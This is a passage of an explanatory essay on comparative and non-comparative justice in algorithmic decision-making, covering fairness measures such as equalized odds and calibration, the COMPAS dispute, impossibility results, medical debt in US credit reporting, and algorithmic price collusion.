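Peters's work suggests a third response, that the judge who gives one offender an extra year may have relied on something irrelevant. Peters thinks justice requires treating a person according to all the relevant criteria and only those, so an employer who rejects a man because he is black wrongs him even if nobody else applies. The judge would likewise wrong the offender if she added the year because she disliked his haircut. But a judge with only one offender to sentence also has to pick some point between one year and two, with nothing relevant to guide her. If picking arbitrarily were enough to wrong an offender,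 she would wrong this one whatever she chose, so the complaint about the extra year makes sense only because somebody else got less.

Hurka draws on the legal scholar David Dolinko to argue that this gives some support to fixed, uniform sentences. A published table, or an algorithm, could pick the same point in the band every time without giving anyone an undeserved sentence. The support is limited because judges with discretion may notice real differences between crimes that a table leaves out, and responding to those differences serves both principles. Hurka also uses the comparative principle to defend some cases of levelling down, which means making someone worse off to achieve equality.

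### Benefits that nobody has a claim to

With gifts and favours, getting nothing is an acceptable outcome. Suppose a retired musician gives free piano lessons to one neighbour's child and not to another's. Neither child had a claim to lessons, so she has satisfied non-comparative justice. Few people would accuse her of comparative injustice either, since private people may choose whom to be generous to. If the town council offered free lessons and its staff chose between similar children on a whim, the parents of those left out would have good reason to complain. The librarian who lets her friends off their fines is like the council, because she is administering a rule for everyone.

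Governments can also impose a burden on some people that they could have imposed on everyone or on no one. *Discrimination is a Comparative Injustice* discusses an authority that gave one landowner a permit but will give a similar landowner a permit only if he grants an easement, a right for others to use part of his land. The authority could lawfully have asked both for an easement. The second landowner's complaint is therefore about the difference in treatment, and applying a principle to his case alone would not reveal it.

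Some complaints about optional benefits are still non-comparative. The same article considers a state that charges a fee for appeals against criminal convictions, though it doesn't have to allow appeals at all. A defendant too poor to pay can argue that ability to pay is an unjust condition for an appeal, regardless of how the state treats anyone else. He has no unconditional right to an appeal, but if the state offers one, he may have a right not to face that condition.

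### How often there is only one deserved outcome

Non-comparative justice therefore guarantees comparative justice only where each person is due a single outcome. Even then, it makes the comparative principle unnecessary only if we can identify that outcome without looking at what other people are due or have received. Both conditions often hold for yes-or-no questions and for amounts fixed by a rule or promise. An innocent person is due no punishment, Abram is due 20, and a claimant who meets the conditions for a benefit is due the sum the rules specify. If two people in such a position are treated differently, the decision about at least one of them is mistaken, and comparison is useful mainly for finding the mistake.

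The conditions hold much less often for decisions about amounts, such as the length of a prison sentence, the mark for an essay or the size of a bonus, because these decisions have more than one acceptable answer.

A loan decision often resembles a question of how much, even though the answer is yes or no. Two banks may set different thresholds because their mistakes cost them different amounts, so one would lend to an applicant whom the other would refuse. Nothing she has done makes either threshold the correct one, and equally accurate models may also produce different estimates of her chance of repaying. Unless a law or the bank's own terms entitle her to the loan, either decision may be compatible with what she is due. If the bank refuses her but lends to someone with the same record, her complaint is comparative.

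## Fairness measures that compare people or groups

A loan applicant who complains that the bank lent to someone with the same record has chosen whom to compare herself with and what to compare. Computer scientists have turned such complaints into formulas, which differ mainly in those two choices. In the formulas below, Ŷ is the bank's decision (1 if it approves, 0 if it refuses), Y is whether the applicant would repay (1) or default (0), G is the applicant's group and S is the score.

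### Approval rates and error rates

Statistical parity, also known as demographic parity, requires equal approval rates:

P(Ŷ = 1 | G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | G = B)

In the loan example, the algorithm approves 56 of the 100 applicants in A and 38 of the 100 in B, so it violates statistical parity. An algorithm that made no mistakes would violate it by more, because it would approve 60 people in A and 30 in B. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, consider this a serious flaw in the measure. They also object that the measure ignores whom the bank approves. A bank could satisfy it by approving 38 reliable borrowers from A and 38 people at random from B.

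*Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) describes how an employer could exploit this gap by deliberately choosing unqualified members of a minority, so that their poor results seem to justify excluding the minority later. An employer with good intentions can also go wrong. Suppose the most talented students in one community go into engineering and the most talented in another go into finance. If the employer recruits only people from finance, in equal proportions from both communities, it will miss the best candidates from the first community.

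Equalized odds, which Hardt and colleagues propose instead, compares people whose outcomes are the same:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, G = B), for y = 0 and y = 1

For y = 0, this makes the false positive rates equal. For y = 1, it means that the same share of repayers in each group gets loans, so the false negative rates are equal too. The loan algorithm meets both conditions because it approves 80 per cent of repayers and 20 per cent of defaulters in each group. Hardt and colleagues call the condition for y = 1 alone "equal opportunity". It requires that people who would repay have the same chance of a loan in either group, and it requires nothing for those who would default.

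An algorithm that makes no mistakes always satisfies equalized odds. Hardt and colleagues show how to make an imperfect one satisfy it by adjusting its decisions afterwards, using a different threshold for each group and sometimes randomization. Two loan applicants with the same score may then get different decisions because they belong to different groups, so a bank that resolves one comparative complaint this way can give someone else grounds for a new one.

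### What a score indicates

Equalized odds starts from what people do and looks back at how the algorithm treated them. Calibration starts from the score and looks at what people with that score go on to do. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, defines it as a comparison between groups, for every score r:

P(Y = 1 | S = r, G = A) = P(Y = 1 | S = r, G = B)

Chouldechova's definition requires that, among people with the same score, an equal share of each group repay. Most definitions of calibration within groups also require that share to equal the score, r. Suppose 100 applicants in each group have a score of 0.7, and 60 of them in each group repay. The scores satisfy Chouldechova's definition because the two shares are equal, but they don't meet the second requirement because 60 per cent is not 70 per cent.

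For yes-or-no decisions, the corresponding measure is predictive parity, which requires equal positive predictive values:

P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, G = A) = P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, G = B)

The loan algorithm violates predictive parity, because 86 per cent of approved applicants repay in A but only 63 per cent in B. Chouldechova points out that even a calibrated score can violate predictive parity once someone applies a threshold. If a bank lends to everyone who scores above 0.5, and most approved applicants score near 0.9 in A but near 0.6 in B, a larger share of them will repay in A.

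### The dispute over COMPAS

In May 2016 the news organisation ProPublica published an investigation of COMPAS, using records from Broward County, Florida. The reporters treated scores above 4, on a scale of 1 to 10, as higher risk and checked whether each defendant reoffended within two years. The table gives their results, along with the base rates that Chouldechova calculated from the same data.

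| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of non-reoffenders rated higher risk (false positive rate) | 44.9% | 23.5% |
| Share of reoffenders rated lower risk (false negative rate) | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Share of all defendants who reoffended (base rate) | 51% | 39% |

ProPublica concluded that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants, because those who did not reoffend were almost twice as likely as their white counterparts to be rated higher-risk. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that the ratings satisfied predictive parity, and its *Response to ProPublica* "unequivocally rejects" the conclusion of racial bias. Other critics of the investigation found that COMPAS was calibrated between the two groups.

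ProPublica's own figures support this defence. In *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, Larson, Mattu and colleagues (2016) reported that COMPAS "correctly predicted recidivism" at similar rates, 63 per cent for Black defendants and 59 per cent for white defendants. Those percentages match the positive predictive values calculated from the table. So the two sides largely agreed about how COMPAS performed but disagreed about which figures showed whether it was fair.

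The data were also disputed. ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* defended how the reporters had selected cases, but *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) identified a mistake in how they had built their two-year dataset. The mistake raised the overall reoffending rate from 36.2 to 45.1 per cent. It also affected the predictive values but had little effect on the false positive and false negative rates, so correcting it does not change ProPublica's main finding. Chouldechova's base rates are probably too high, because she prepared the data in the same way.

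According to Green's *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness* (2022), ProPublica's measure reflects the principle that people who go on to act in the same way should get similar treatment, while Northpointe's reflects the principle that people who are equally likely to reoffend should. Both are versions of treating like cases alike, so, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, that principle cannot settle the dispute. This fits Westen's view that the principle is empty.

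When deciding a case, a judge can see that two defendants have the same score, but cannot yet know that neither will reoffend. ProPublica's comparison of defendants who did not reoffend is therefore possible only afterwards. It is still relevant, because people stayed in jail needlessly even if nobody could have identified them at the time.

Chouldechova calculates how unequal error rates could affect sentences. Suppose a court gives the minimum sentence to everyone rated low-risk and the maximum to everyone rated high-risk. Among people who would not reoffend, the gap between the groups' average sentences then equals the gap between their false positive rates multiplied by the difference between the maximum and minimum sentences. With ProPublica's rates and sentences of one and three years, Black defendants who would not reoffend would get about five months more on average than white defendants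 who would not.

### Why the measures conflict

Northpointe could not have satisfied ProPublica by correcting the error rates and keeping everything else the same. Chouldechova shows this with an equation in which p is the base rate, PPV is the positive predictive value, and FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates:

FPR = p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × (1 − FNR)

The equation follows from counting the people with a positive prediction. Out of N people, N × p × (1 − FNR) are correct positives and N × (1 − p) × FPR are mistaken ones. The ratio of mistaken to correct positives is also (1 − PPV) / PPV, and rearranging gives the equation. If two groups have the same PPV and the same FNR but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ.

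In group A of the loan example, the bank approves one defaulter for every six repayers. To match that ratio in group B while still approving 24 repayers, it could approve only 4 defaulters instead of 14. The false positive rate in B would fall to about 6 per cent, while the rate in A stayed at 20 per cent. The bank would achieve predictive parity by being much stricter with defaulters from B than with those from A.

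Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, prove a similar result for scores. Their result concerns calibration within groups and two "balance" conditions, which adapt equal error rates to scores. Among people who have the predicted property, the average score must be the same in both groups, and the same must hold among people who lack it. A scoring system can meet all three conditions only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates.

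The proof is short enough to work through with the loan example. Let x be the average score of those who would default and y the average score of those who would repay. Balance makes x and y the same in both groups. Calibration makes the total of all the scores in a group equal to the number of repayers. For example, if ten people have a score of 0.7, their scores add up to 7, and 7 of them repay. With 40 defaulters and 60 repayers in A, and 70 defaulters and 30 repayers in B, this gives two equations:

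40x + 60y = 60

70x + 30y = 30

The only solution is x = 0 and y = 1, so every defaulter has a score of 0 and every repayer a score of 1. If the base rates were equal, the two equations would be the same and have many solutions.

Kleinberg and colleagues also show that even approximately meeting all three conditions requires nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal base rates. The result holds for human judges as well as algorithms, because the proof doesn't depend on how anyone arrives at the scores. Statistical parity also conflicts with calibration in this example, because parity requires equal average scores, while calibrated scores average 0.6 in A and 0.3 in B.

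Green argues that the conflict limits reformers only because they look at single decisions in isolation. They could instead reduce the social inequalities that produce different base rates, or reduce the harm that a bad score does. Neither approach changes the mathematics, but equal base rates are one of Kleinberg and colleagues' two exceptions, and milder consequences would make the remaining differences less important. A court sentencing someone now would still have to decide which measure to give up.

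### Comparing individuals

A group measure can hold while a bank treats two very similar applicants differently. Dwork and colleagues therefore propose individual fairness, which requires similar people to have similar chances. In their notation, d(x, y) is the distance between persons x and y, a number that says how different they are for the task at hand. Mx is the set of probabilities that the algorithm gives x for each outcome, and D measures how far apart two such sets are. The requirement is:

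D(Mx, My) ≤ d(x, y)

For a yes-or-no decision, D can be the difference between two people's chances of approval. If two applicants are 0.1 apart and their chances are 70 per cent and 40 per cent, D is 0.3, which is greater than 0.1, so the algorithm breaches individual fairness.

Dwork and colleagues suggest that a regulator or civil rights organisation could propose the distances between people, and want these to be public and open to revision. Critics reply that deciding who is similar is most of the problem. A bank and a hardship fund, for instance, would set different distances between the same two people.

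Individual fairness can also rule out sharp cutoffs. With a threshold of 0.75, an applicant who scores 0.749 has no chance of a loan, while one who scores 0.751 is certain to get it. This clearly breaches the requirement if the distance between them is tiny. Dwork and colleagues therefore allow lotteries in which the chance of approval rises gradually with the score. An applicant may still lose such a lottery while a slightly weaker one wins, so individual fairness equalises their chances, not their outcomes.

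Individual fairness also limits how far approval rates can differ between groups. Suppose the distance is 0 between two repayers or two defaulters, and 1 between a repayer and a defaulter. For group B to have the same make-up as group A, 30 of its 100 members would have to change from defaulters to repayers. The average change across the group, called the earthmover distance, is therefore 0.3. Dwork and colleagues prove that, when distances lie between 0 and 1, the earthmover distance is the largest gap in approval rates that individual fairness allows. An algorithm that made no mistakes would reach this limit, approving 60 per cent of group A and 30 per cent of group B.

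The inequality expresses only half of the comparative principle, because it limits how differently a bank may treat similar people but doesn't require the bank to treat dissimilar people differently.

Meritocratic fairness adds a direction. Joseph, Kearns and colleagues (2016), in *Fairness in Learning*, require that a worse applicant never has a better chance than a better one. If π is a person's chance of selection and q is their quality, then for any persons i and j:

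π(i) > π(j) only if q(i) > q(j)

Equally good applicants must therefore have equal chances. *Fair Algorithms for Infinite and Contextual Bandits* (2016), a follow-up paper, points out that this definition does not refer to groups.

These measures depend on how "quality" is defined. Joseph and colleagues define it as the expected reward to whoever makes the choice, which is a narrow idea of merit. A borrower who runs up late fees might be worth more to a bank than one who always pays on time. *Meritocratic Fairness for Cross-Population Selection* instead uses a person's rank within their own population, so that a selector can choose among footballers, mathematicians and singers. A singer's quality then depends on the other singers, and her chance of selection depends on how her quality compares with everyone else's.

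Meritocratic fairness is harder to satisfy while an algorithm is still learning which applicants are better. Learning algorithms usually try options that look promising, and some of these turn out to be worse. Joseph and colleagues' rule does not allow an algorithm to favour one applicant over another until it has strong evidence that the first is better. In their basic model, there are k types of applicant, and the algorithm learns about a type only by choosing someone of that type. The number of rounds it needs before it starts to perform well is roughly proportional to k without the rule and proportional to k³ with it.

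A decision rule can sometimes satisfy fairness measures for both individuals and groups. *Fixed Points and Stochastic Meritocracies* (2025) models a college that knows whether each applicant is a "high" or "low" type. The college admits high types first, and admits the same share of each type from every group. If there are more high types than places, for instance, it might admit half of the high types in each group. This rule satisfies both meritocratic fairness and equalized odds, but only because the college knows the types. A bank, by contrast, has to estimate who will repay.

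### Refusing all 200 applicants

Suppose the bank in the loan example refuses everyone. The approval rate is zero in both groups, which satisfies statistical parity. The false positive rate is zero and the false negative rate is 100 per cent in both groups, which satisfies equalized odds. Every applicant has the same zero chance of approval, which satisfies individual fairness and Joseph and colleagues' version of meritocratic fairness. Predictive parity cannot be assessed, because there are no approved applicants to compare.

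Hardt et al. and Dwork et al. both acknowledge that treating everybody identically meets their fairness conditions. They expect the bank's own interests to rule this out, so they look for the most useful algorithm among those that meet the conditions. This is reasonable for a bank that wants to make loans, but the objection to refusing the 90 people who would have repaid then comes from the bank's interest in profit, not from the fairness measure.

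### A test for comparative measures

Some requirements called fairness measures might not be comparative. Ben-David, Gourdeau and colleagues (2025) offer a formal way to check in *What's Individual about Individual Fairness?* They argue that if everyone in a population has the same recorded features, any fairness measure must rate every decision rule as fair, because there is nobody different to compare anyone with. They add that a measure's rating of a rule in any population must depend only on how the rule treats the people in it.

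Accuracy fails the test. If all applicants have the same record and would repay, a bank that refuses them all is wrong every time, so its accuracy is zero. Statistical parity passes because Ben-David and colleagues define groups by people's recorded features. Applicants with the same record therefore all belong to one group, and there is no other group whose approval rate could differ. Equalized odds passes for the same reason. Individual fairness and meritocratic fairness pass because everyone with the same record has the same chance of approval.

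Ben-David and colleagues connect the test to Feinberg's distinction. They imagine a student who is rejected by one university and graduates with distinction from another. Her success suggests that the first university misjudged her, but in their view it doesn't by itself show unfairness. Her claim of unfairness becomes more convincing if she can point to a friend from the same school who got in with lower grades. Like the writers who reserve "fairness" for the comparative principle, they treat whether a single decision was correct as a matter of non-comparative justice.

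A measure fails the test if it can find a breach where no comparison is possible, and such a measure cannot be purely comparative. Passing the test is weaker evidence, because a measure can pass without comparing anyone. For example, a rule would pass if it called an algorithm unfair for making any mistake, except where there is only one kind of person.

### How many people it takes to prove a breach

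Ben-David and colleagues also use comparisons to separate individual measures from group measures. An "evidence set" is a small set of people whose treatment proves that a decision rule is unfair, regardless of who else is in the population or how the rule treats those other people. A measure counts as individual if, for some fixed number k, every violation of it has an evidence set of at most k people.

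Unequal treatment of two people can be enough to violate individual fairness. If two applicants are 0.1 apart and their chances of approval differ by 0.3, the measure is violated regardless of the other 198 applicants. Two people are also enough to violate meritocratic fairness, for example when a better applicant has a lower chance of approval than a worse one.

No fixed number of cases is enough to prove a breach of statistical parity. Ten approved applicants from group A and ten refused applicants from group B don't prove one, because the full list might also contain ten refused applicants from A and ten approved applicants from B, which would make both approval rates 50 per cent. Any number of cases can be offset in this way. If the rest of the list contains, for each person already counted, one person from the other group who received the same decision, the two rates are equal. For equalized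 odds, the added person must also have the same outcome. Only the complete list can prove a breach, although a large random sample can make one very likely.

Some individual measures require comparing more than two people. Ben-David and colleagues suggest a "convexity requirement", under which an applicant whose features lie between those of approved applicants should also be approved. If a bank approves people with incomes of 20,000 and 40,000 but refuses someone with 30,000, those three decisions show a breach. With more features, showing a breach can take more people, but never more than the number of features plus two.

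The 12 people in group A who would have repaid but did not get loans cannot prove a breach of equalized odds from their own cases. Ben-David and colleagues observe that each of them can show only that the algorithm got her own case wrong, which is a non-comparative complaint. Under an individual measure, she can make a comparative complaint by comparing her case with another applicant's.

Pointing to a similar applicant who got a different result may not be enough to show unfairness. If the bank uses a lottery, the two may have had the same chance, and only someone who can inspect the algorithm will know. Dwork and colleagues' measure also doesn't identify which of the two the bank has wronged, because it detects only a difference. Ben-David and colleagues think an individual measure should identify who was treated worse, as meritocratic fairness does.

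### Whether fairness requires calibration

Because the measures conflict, philosophers have asked whether fairness requires all of them. Hedden considered eleven statistical criteria and argued that only calibration within groups is necessary for fairness. If a score of 0.7 corresponded to different chances of repaying in groups A and B, a bank would have to interpret it differently depending on the applicant's group. In Hedden's view, that seems to amount to treating people differently because of their group.

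Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, replies that each person belongs to many groups. Suppose 100 applicants in A and 100 in B have a score of 0.7, and 70 in each group repay. The scores are calibrated for A and B. But suppose A's applicants are 50 homeowners, of whom 45 repay, and 50 renters, of whom 25 repay. For a renter in A, the score of 0.7 indicates a 70 per cent chance of repaying if we consider her as a member of A, or a 50 per cent chance if we consider her as a renter in A. Philosophers call this choice of group the reference class problem. Hu objects that Hedden and others assume an answer to it without arguing for one.

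Requiring calibration for every possible group won't help, because only a perfect algorithm could meet that requirement. As Hu points out, if an algorithm makes mistakes, its scores will not be calibrated for the group made up of just the people it is wrong about.

A defender of calibration could answer that nobody can identify such a group until the loans have come due, so a bank need only consider groups it can recognise in advance. This would exclude the group of mistakes but not the renters, whom the bank can recognise in advance. The defender could also say that calibration matters for groups with a history of discrimination, such as racial groups. That may be right, but the reason for calibration would then be that differences in what scores mean are especially harmful to those groups, not that calibration gives every individual's score the same meaning.

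Lippert-Rasmussen (2024), in *Algorithmic and Non-Algorithmic Fairness*, gives a different argument against calibration as a requirement of fairness. Because of past sexism, men may be more likely than women to have the qualifications for certain jobs. A man and a woman whom an employer rates equally highly may then have different chances of being qualified. Lippert-Rasmussen thinks few of us would want the employer to adjust the ratings to correct this. If hiring and sentencing are alike in this respect, calibration is not necessary for fairness in sentencing either.

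In the loan example, approval is a better sign of repayment in A than in B, and one way to remove the difference is to be stricter with applicants from B. If their lower base rate results from past discrimination, stricter treatment disadvantages them again. Lippert-Rasmussen is less certain about which of the argument's assumptions to give up, and accepts that poor calibration may be unfair when it has causes other than different base rates, such as a stereotype that one group is dangerous.

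In 2022, Benjamin Eva proposed a different requirement, called "base rate tracking". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, it requires the average scores of groups to reflect their base rates, because it would be unfair to treat two groups as equally risky when one is riskier. This resembles the half of the comparative principle that individual fairness leaves out, which is that relevantly different cases should be treated differently. The encyclopedia offers airport screening as a reason to doubt that this intuition is universal. Airports screen everyone's bags even though some passengers pose more risk than others, and many people think the screening is fair because it applies to everyone.

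Base rate tracking does not avoid the impossibility result either. Kleinberg and colleagues' proof uses calibration only to show that each group's average score equals its base rate. If base rate tracking requires the same equality, the same two equations follow, and only a perfect algorithm can satisfy them when the groups' base rates differ.

### The second clause of calibration

Hedden's definition of calibration has two clauses. Among people with a given score, the share who have the predicted property must be the same in each group, and it must also equal the score. The second clause fails Ben-David and colleagues' test because scores can breach it even when no comparison between people or groups is possible. This happens if every applicant has the same record and a score of 0.9, but only half of them repay their loans.

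The second clause also makes the first one redundant. If 70 per cent of the people with a score of 0.7 repay in A, and 70 per cent repay in B, the two shares are equal. Kleinberg and colleagues' definition leaves out the equality and requires only that the scores be right in each group. The parking fines come out equal in the same way, because every officer correctly applies the same fixed amount. So calibration with the second clause is a standard of accuracy for each group, and equality between groups is a by-product. Chouldechova's version, which lacks that clause, is purely comparative.

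Hedden's argument about what a score indicates supports the comparative clause much better than the other clause. Suppose a bank's scores are too low by the same amount in groups A and B, so that 70 per cent of the people with a score of 0.5 repay. The score indicates the same thing in both groups, so the bank has no reason to interpret it differently for each. An applicant whom the bank refuses because of this score can complain that it was too low, but not that the other group's scores were more generous. Her complaint doesn't depend on how the bank treated anyone else, although the evidence for it comes from whether other people with the same score repaid.

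## Decisions that treat everyone alike and still wrong them

An applicant whose credit score is too low can have a valid complaint even if the bank scores everyone else too low by the same amount. Fazelpour and Lipton (2020), in *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective*, argue that research on algorithmic fairness overlooks such complaints because it nearly always defines fairness by comparing how people are treated. Their example is a judge who denies parole to every defendant, whatever the facts of the case. The judge treats no defendant better than another, but still relies on legally irrelevant factors, ignores the defendants' right to due process, and keeps at least some of them in prison for longer than they deserve.

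Fazelpour and Lipton blame the way researchers build fairness measures. Researchers start from a picture of a fair world, turn it into a formula, and treat any departure from the formula as unfairness. If the picture leaves out some kind of injustice, nobody using the formula will find it. Fazelpour and Lipton add that the measures also miss some comparative injustices, because they usually compare only legally protected groups, such as races or sexes. An employer who marks people down for their height or weight, when neither affects the job, may pass every test.

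Checks for accuracy and calibration catch some of these wrongs. The parole judge's decisions would be very inaccurate if many of the defendants were safe to release, and the second clause of calibration can detect scores that are too low for everyone. But both checks only compare predictions with what people went on to do, so they can't detect a wrong when the predictions are right.

### Ten years for jaywalking

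Suppose a city uses cameras to identify jaywalkers, the software never makes a mistake, and the courts send every jaywalker to prison for ten years. The system satisfies equalized odds and predictive parity because it makes no mistakes. It also satisfies individual fairness if the similarity metric places jaywalkers at distance 0 from one another and at distance 1 from everyone else.

None of these formulas includes the length of the sentence. If the city replaced ten years in prison with a small fine, the results would be the same. Chouldechova's calculation for COMPAS does include sentences, but it gives only the difference between two groups' averages, which is zero here for people who have not jaywalked.

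Ten years would be too long for jaywalking even if burglars got more. Suppose the city also raised the sentence for burglary to thirty years and the sentence for murder to life. Jaywalking, the least serious of the three crimes, would then get the lightest sentence, but ten years for crossing a road would still be far too much. The usual sentence for burglary is evidence of what jaywalking deserves, much as last year's baron could be evidence of the standard for a peerage, so relying on it does not make the complaint comparative. Hurka may be right that a crime deserves only a vague band of sentences, but no plausible band for jaywalking includes ten years.

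### Medical debt and credit scores

A decision can also rest on the wrong kind of fact. In the United States, credit reports can include unpaid medical bills, which can lower a person's credit score. Imagine that Rosa was unconscious when an ambulance took her to hospital. Her insurer refused to cover the full cost, and the hospital passed the rest of the bill to a debt collector. When a bank refuses her a loan because of this debt, she objects that it is not a proper reason. Her complaint is non-comparative, because it would stand even if every applicant had a medical debt and lost the same number of points for it.

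The National Consumer Law Center, an American advocacy organisation, points out that people often can't plan for, avoid or afford medical debt (NCLC 2025). It also argues that medical debts have "little to no predictive value" for repayment, and that many bills are for the wrong amount or for money the patient doesn't owe. If the debts don't predict repayment or the bills are wrong, a bank already has reason to ignore them, because it wants accurate predictions. It is harder to say whether a bank may use a debt that is correctly recorded and does predict default, but wasn't the borrower's fault.

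The credit industry's main argument is accuracy. ConsumerAffairs' *Court strikes down Biden-era rule banning medical debt from credit reports* reports that industry groups consider lenders' continued access to this information vital for accurate credit reporting. A lender could add that a loan is not a reward for good conduct. If Rosa owes 20,000, she has less money for repayments, however the debt arose. Banks also consider income, and few people think they should ignore a low income just because the applicant lost her job through no fault of her own.

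This is a good argument for counting what Rosa owes now, but a much weaker one for counting a bill she has since paid. The paid bill no longer reduces what she can afford, so it matters only as evidence of how she handles debt, and a bill for emergency treatment is weak evidence of that.

In *Which Data Fairly Differentiate?*, the sociologist Barbara Kiviat surveyed Americans about the data that insurers and lenders use. People drew strong moral distinctions between types of data even when told that the data predicted insurance claims or loan defaults. They asked whether the data had a logical connection to the outcome, and whether a company's categories lumped together people who were morally different. Medical debt is obviously connected to what someone can afford to repay, but the same entry on a credit report could describe Rosa or a man who ignored a bill he could easily have paid. Public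 opinion doesn't settle what lenders owe their customers, but these findings suggest that better predictions alone would not answer Rosa's complaint.

### The American rules in late 2026

In 2022 the three national credit bureaus, Equifax, Experian and TransUnion, agreed to leave medical debts off credit reports if they had been paid or were less than a year overdue. Since spring 2023 they have also left off medical debts under $500.

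The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, went further in January 2025, issuing a rule that barred credit bureaus from including medical debt in reports to lenders and barred lenders from considering it. The rule would have removed unpaid medical debt from the reports of about 15 million people, according to CBS News' *Federal judge reverses a CFPB rule to strip medical debt from credit*. A federal court in Texas struck it down on 11 July 2025, after the CFPB, by then under the Trump administration, had joined the industry in asking the court to do so. The court reasoned that the Fair Credit Reporting Act allows bureaus to report medical debts in a coded form that conceals the provider's name and the type of treatment, and allows lenders to use that information, as quoted in *Federal court finds that FCRA expressly permits credit reports to include medical* (2025),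 a statement by the credit bureaus' trade association, CDIA.

NCLC counted fifteen states with their own restrictions in September 2026, as well as the District of Columbia, which passed its law that August. Some of the laws stop hospitals and debt collectors from sending medical debts to the bureaus, and others stop the bureaus from reporting them. California's also stops lenders from using them.

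Courts disagree about whether the federal act overrides these state laws. In 2022 a federal appeals court upheld a Maine law that delayed the reporting of medical debt. The CFPB took a similar view that year but reversed it in October 2025 in a nonbinding rule. On 10 August 2026 another federal court in Texas blocked a state law against reporting certain bills from providers outside a patient's insurance network. Orrick's *District court holds FCRA expressly preempts Texas law barring out-of-network medical debts* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that the court rejected the industry's broadest argument and deferred to neither of the CFPB's positions. In September 2026, challenges to Colorado's law and to a stricter version of Maine's were still pending.

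A lender may therefore be able to hold Rosa's hospital bill against her in Texas but not in California. The court rulings are about who has the power to restrict the use of medical debt, so they do not settle whether such debt is a fair reason to refuse someone a loan.

### Prices that are too high for everyone

In 2015 American prosecutors charged David Topkins, who sold posters on Amazon, with fixing prices. He and other sellers had agreed to use a pricing algorithm that kept their prices high. In *Developing a Philosophical Framework for Fair Machine Learning*, Michelson (2023) considers whether algorithms could keep prices high without an agreement.

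Economists have tested this in simulated markets. Each firm's algorithm tries different prices, records the profits and gradually shifts towards the prices that are most profitable over time. If undercutting a rival leads the rival's algorithm to cut its price too, both firms earn less than they would have by keeping prices high. The algorithms can therefore settle on high prices even though nobody programmed them to cooperate.

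To measure the effect, economists use the average profit gain:

Δ = (π − πN) / (πM − πN)

Here π is the average profit per firm in the simulation, πN is the profit under competition and πM is the profit if the firms act together as a monopoly. If a firm would earn 100 under competition and 200 under monopoly, but earns 170, the profit gain is 0.7. This formula compares the market with the same market under competition, not one customer with another.

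Michelson wrote in 2023 that the evidence for algorithmic collusion came entirely from simulations. In 2024 Stephanie Assad, Robert Clark, Daniel Ershov and Lei Xu published evidence from petrol stations in Germany. They used sudden changes in how stations set prices to identify those that had probably adopted pricing software. Profit margins rose at these stations only if they had local competitors, and where two stations competed, margins rose only if both had adopted the software. This pattern suggests that the software weakened competition, because stations without competitors should also have gained if it had merely been good at finding profitable prices.

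Michelson calls overcharging everyone a non-comparative harm, because customers are worse off than they would be under competition, whatever happens to other customers. Overcharging can also cause comparative harms, such as when a high price for an essential product hurts poorer customers more, or when an algorithm charges some people more than others.

The non-comparative harm is less clearly an injustice. Michelson uses "harm" and "injustice" interchangeably, but a customer can be worse off without getting less than she is due. Someone who pays a high price for a painting because only one gallery sells the artist's work is also worse off than she would be under competition, but few people would say the gallery has wronged her.

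A better argument starts from what justifies leaving prices to the market. We accept that sellers may charge what they like partly because customers can go elsewhere. Michelson notes that collusion undermines this justification, since customers lose that protection while sellers keep their freedom. Customers therefore have a plausible claim against firms that knowingly leave colluding software running, and people who need the product have a stronger one. It is harder to say that a petrol station wrongs its customers if the owner doesn't know why the software raised its prices.

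### A borrower's name

Algorithms sometimes rely on coincidences in their training data. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a hypothetical bank whose past customers happen to include several women called Jamila, all of whom defaulted. An algorithm trained on these records may treat the name as a sign of default and refuse a loan to the next applicant called Jamila, even if she would repay it.

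Such patterns are bound to turn up in large sets of records. Suppose 20 per cent of a bank's customers default, and its records include 1,000 first names that each belong to exactly three customers. If names have nothing to do with repayment, the chance that all three customers with a given name default is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8 per cent. Chance alone should therefore produce about eight names whose holders all defaulted.

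A name may also correlate with race, in which case using it could disadvantage a racial group. If it does not, refusing a few applicants named Jamila will hardly change the approval or error rates of any large group, so group fairness measures are unlikely to reveal the problem. Individual fairness could reveal it if whoever sets the distances between applicants ignores names. Jamila would then be at distance 0 from a woman called Joan with the same finances, and the bank would have to give them the same chance of approval. Comparative measures can therefore sometimes detect this kind of wrong, although Jamila could also object to the use of her name without comparing herself to anyone.

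### Equally accurate models that disagree

An applicant's result can also depend on which of several good models the bank uses. The algorithm in the loan example misjudges 40 of the 200 applicants. Suppose another company offers a model that makes the same number of each kind of mistake in each group but misjudges 40 different applicants. The two models give different results for 80 applicants, or 40 per cent of the total. But they have the same accuracy, error rates and positive predictive values, so none of these measures gives the bank a reason to prefer either model.

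Models rarely differ as much as that, but the differences can be large. In 2020 the computer scientists Charles Marx, Flavio Calmon and Berk Ustun measured these differences using ProPublica's COMPAS data. A model only 1 per cent less accurate than the best one gave a different prediction for more than 17 per cent of defendants. For 44 per cent of defendants, the prediction would depend on which model within that margin a court chose.

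A defendant in that 44 per cent can complain that a model just as good, or nearly so, would have rated him low-risk. This complaint is non-comparative, because he is comparing two ways of judging him, not his treatment with anyone else's. On its own it is not strong, since he has no more right to the favourable model than to the unfavourable one. But the disagreement shows that the evidence about him is weak. A court that knows this and could easily examine his case more closely has less excuse for treating one model's rating as settled.

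### Refused by every lender

The philosopher Kathleen Creel and the legal scholar Deborah Hellman think arbitrariness matters morally when it leads to widespread exclusion from important opportunities, as the Stanford Encyclopedia reports, but they deny that an arbitrary decision is a moral problem in itself. They reason that a bank that turns Jamila away because of her name is bad at making money. Its shareholders may object, but the bank does not owe it to applicants to pursue profit efficiently.

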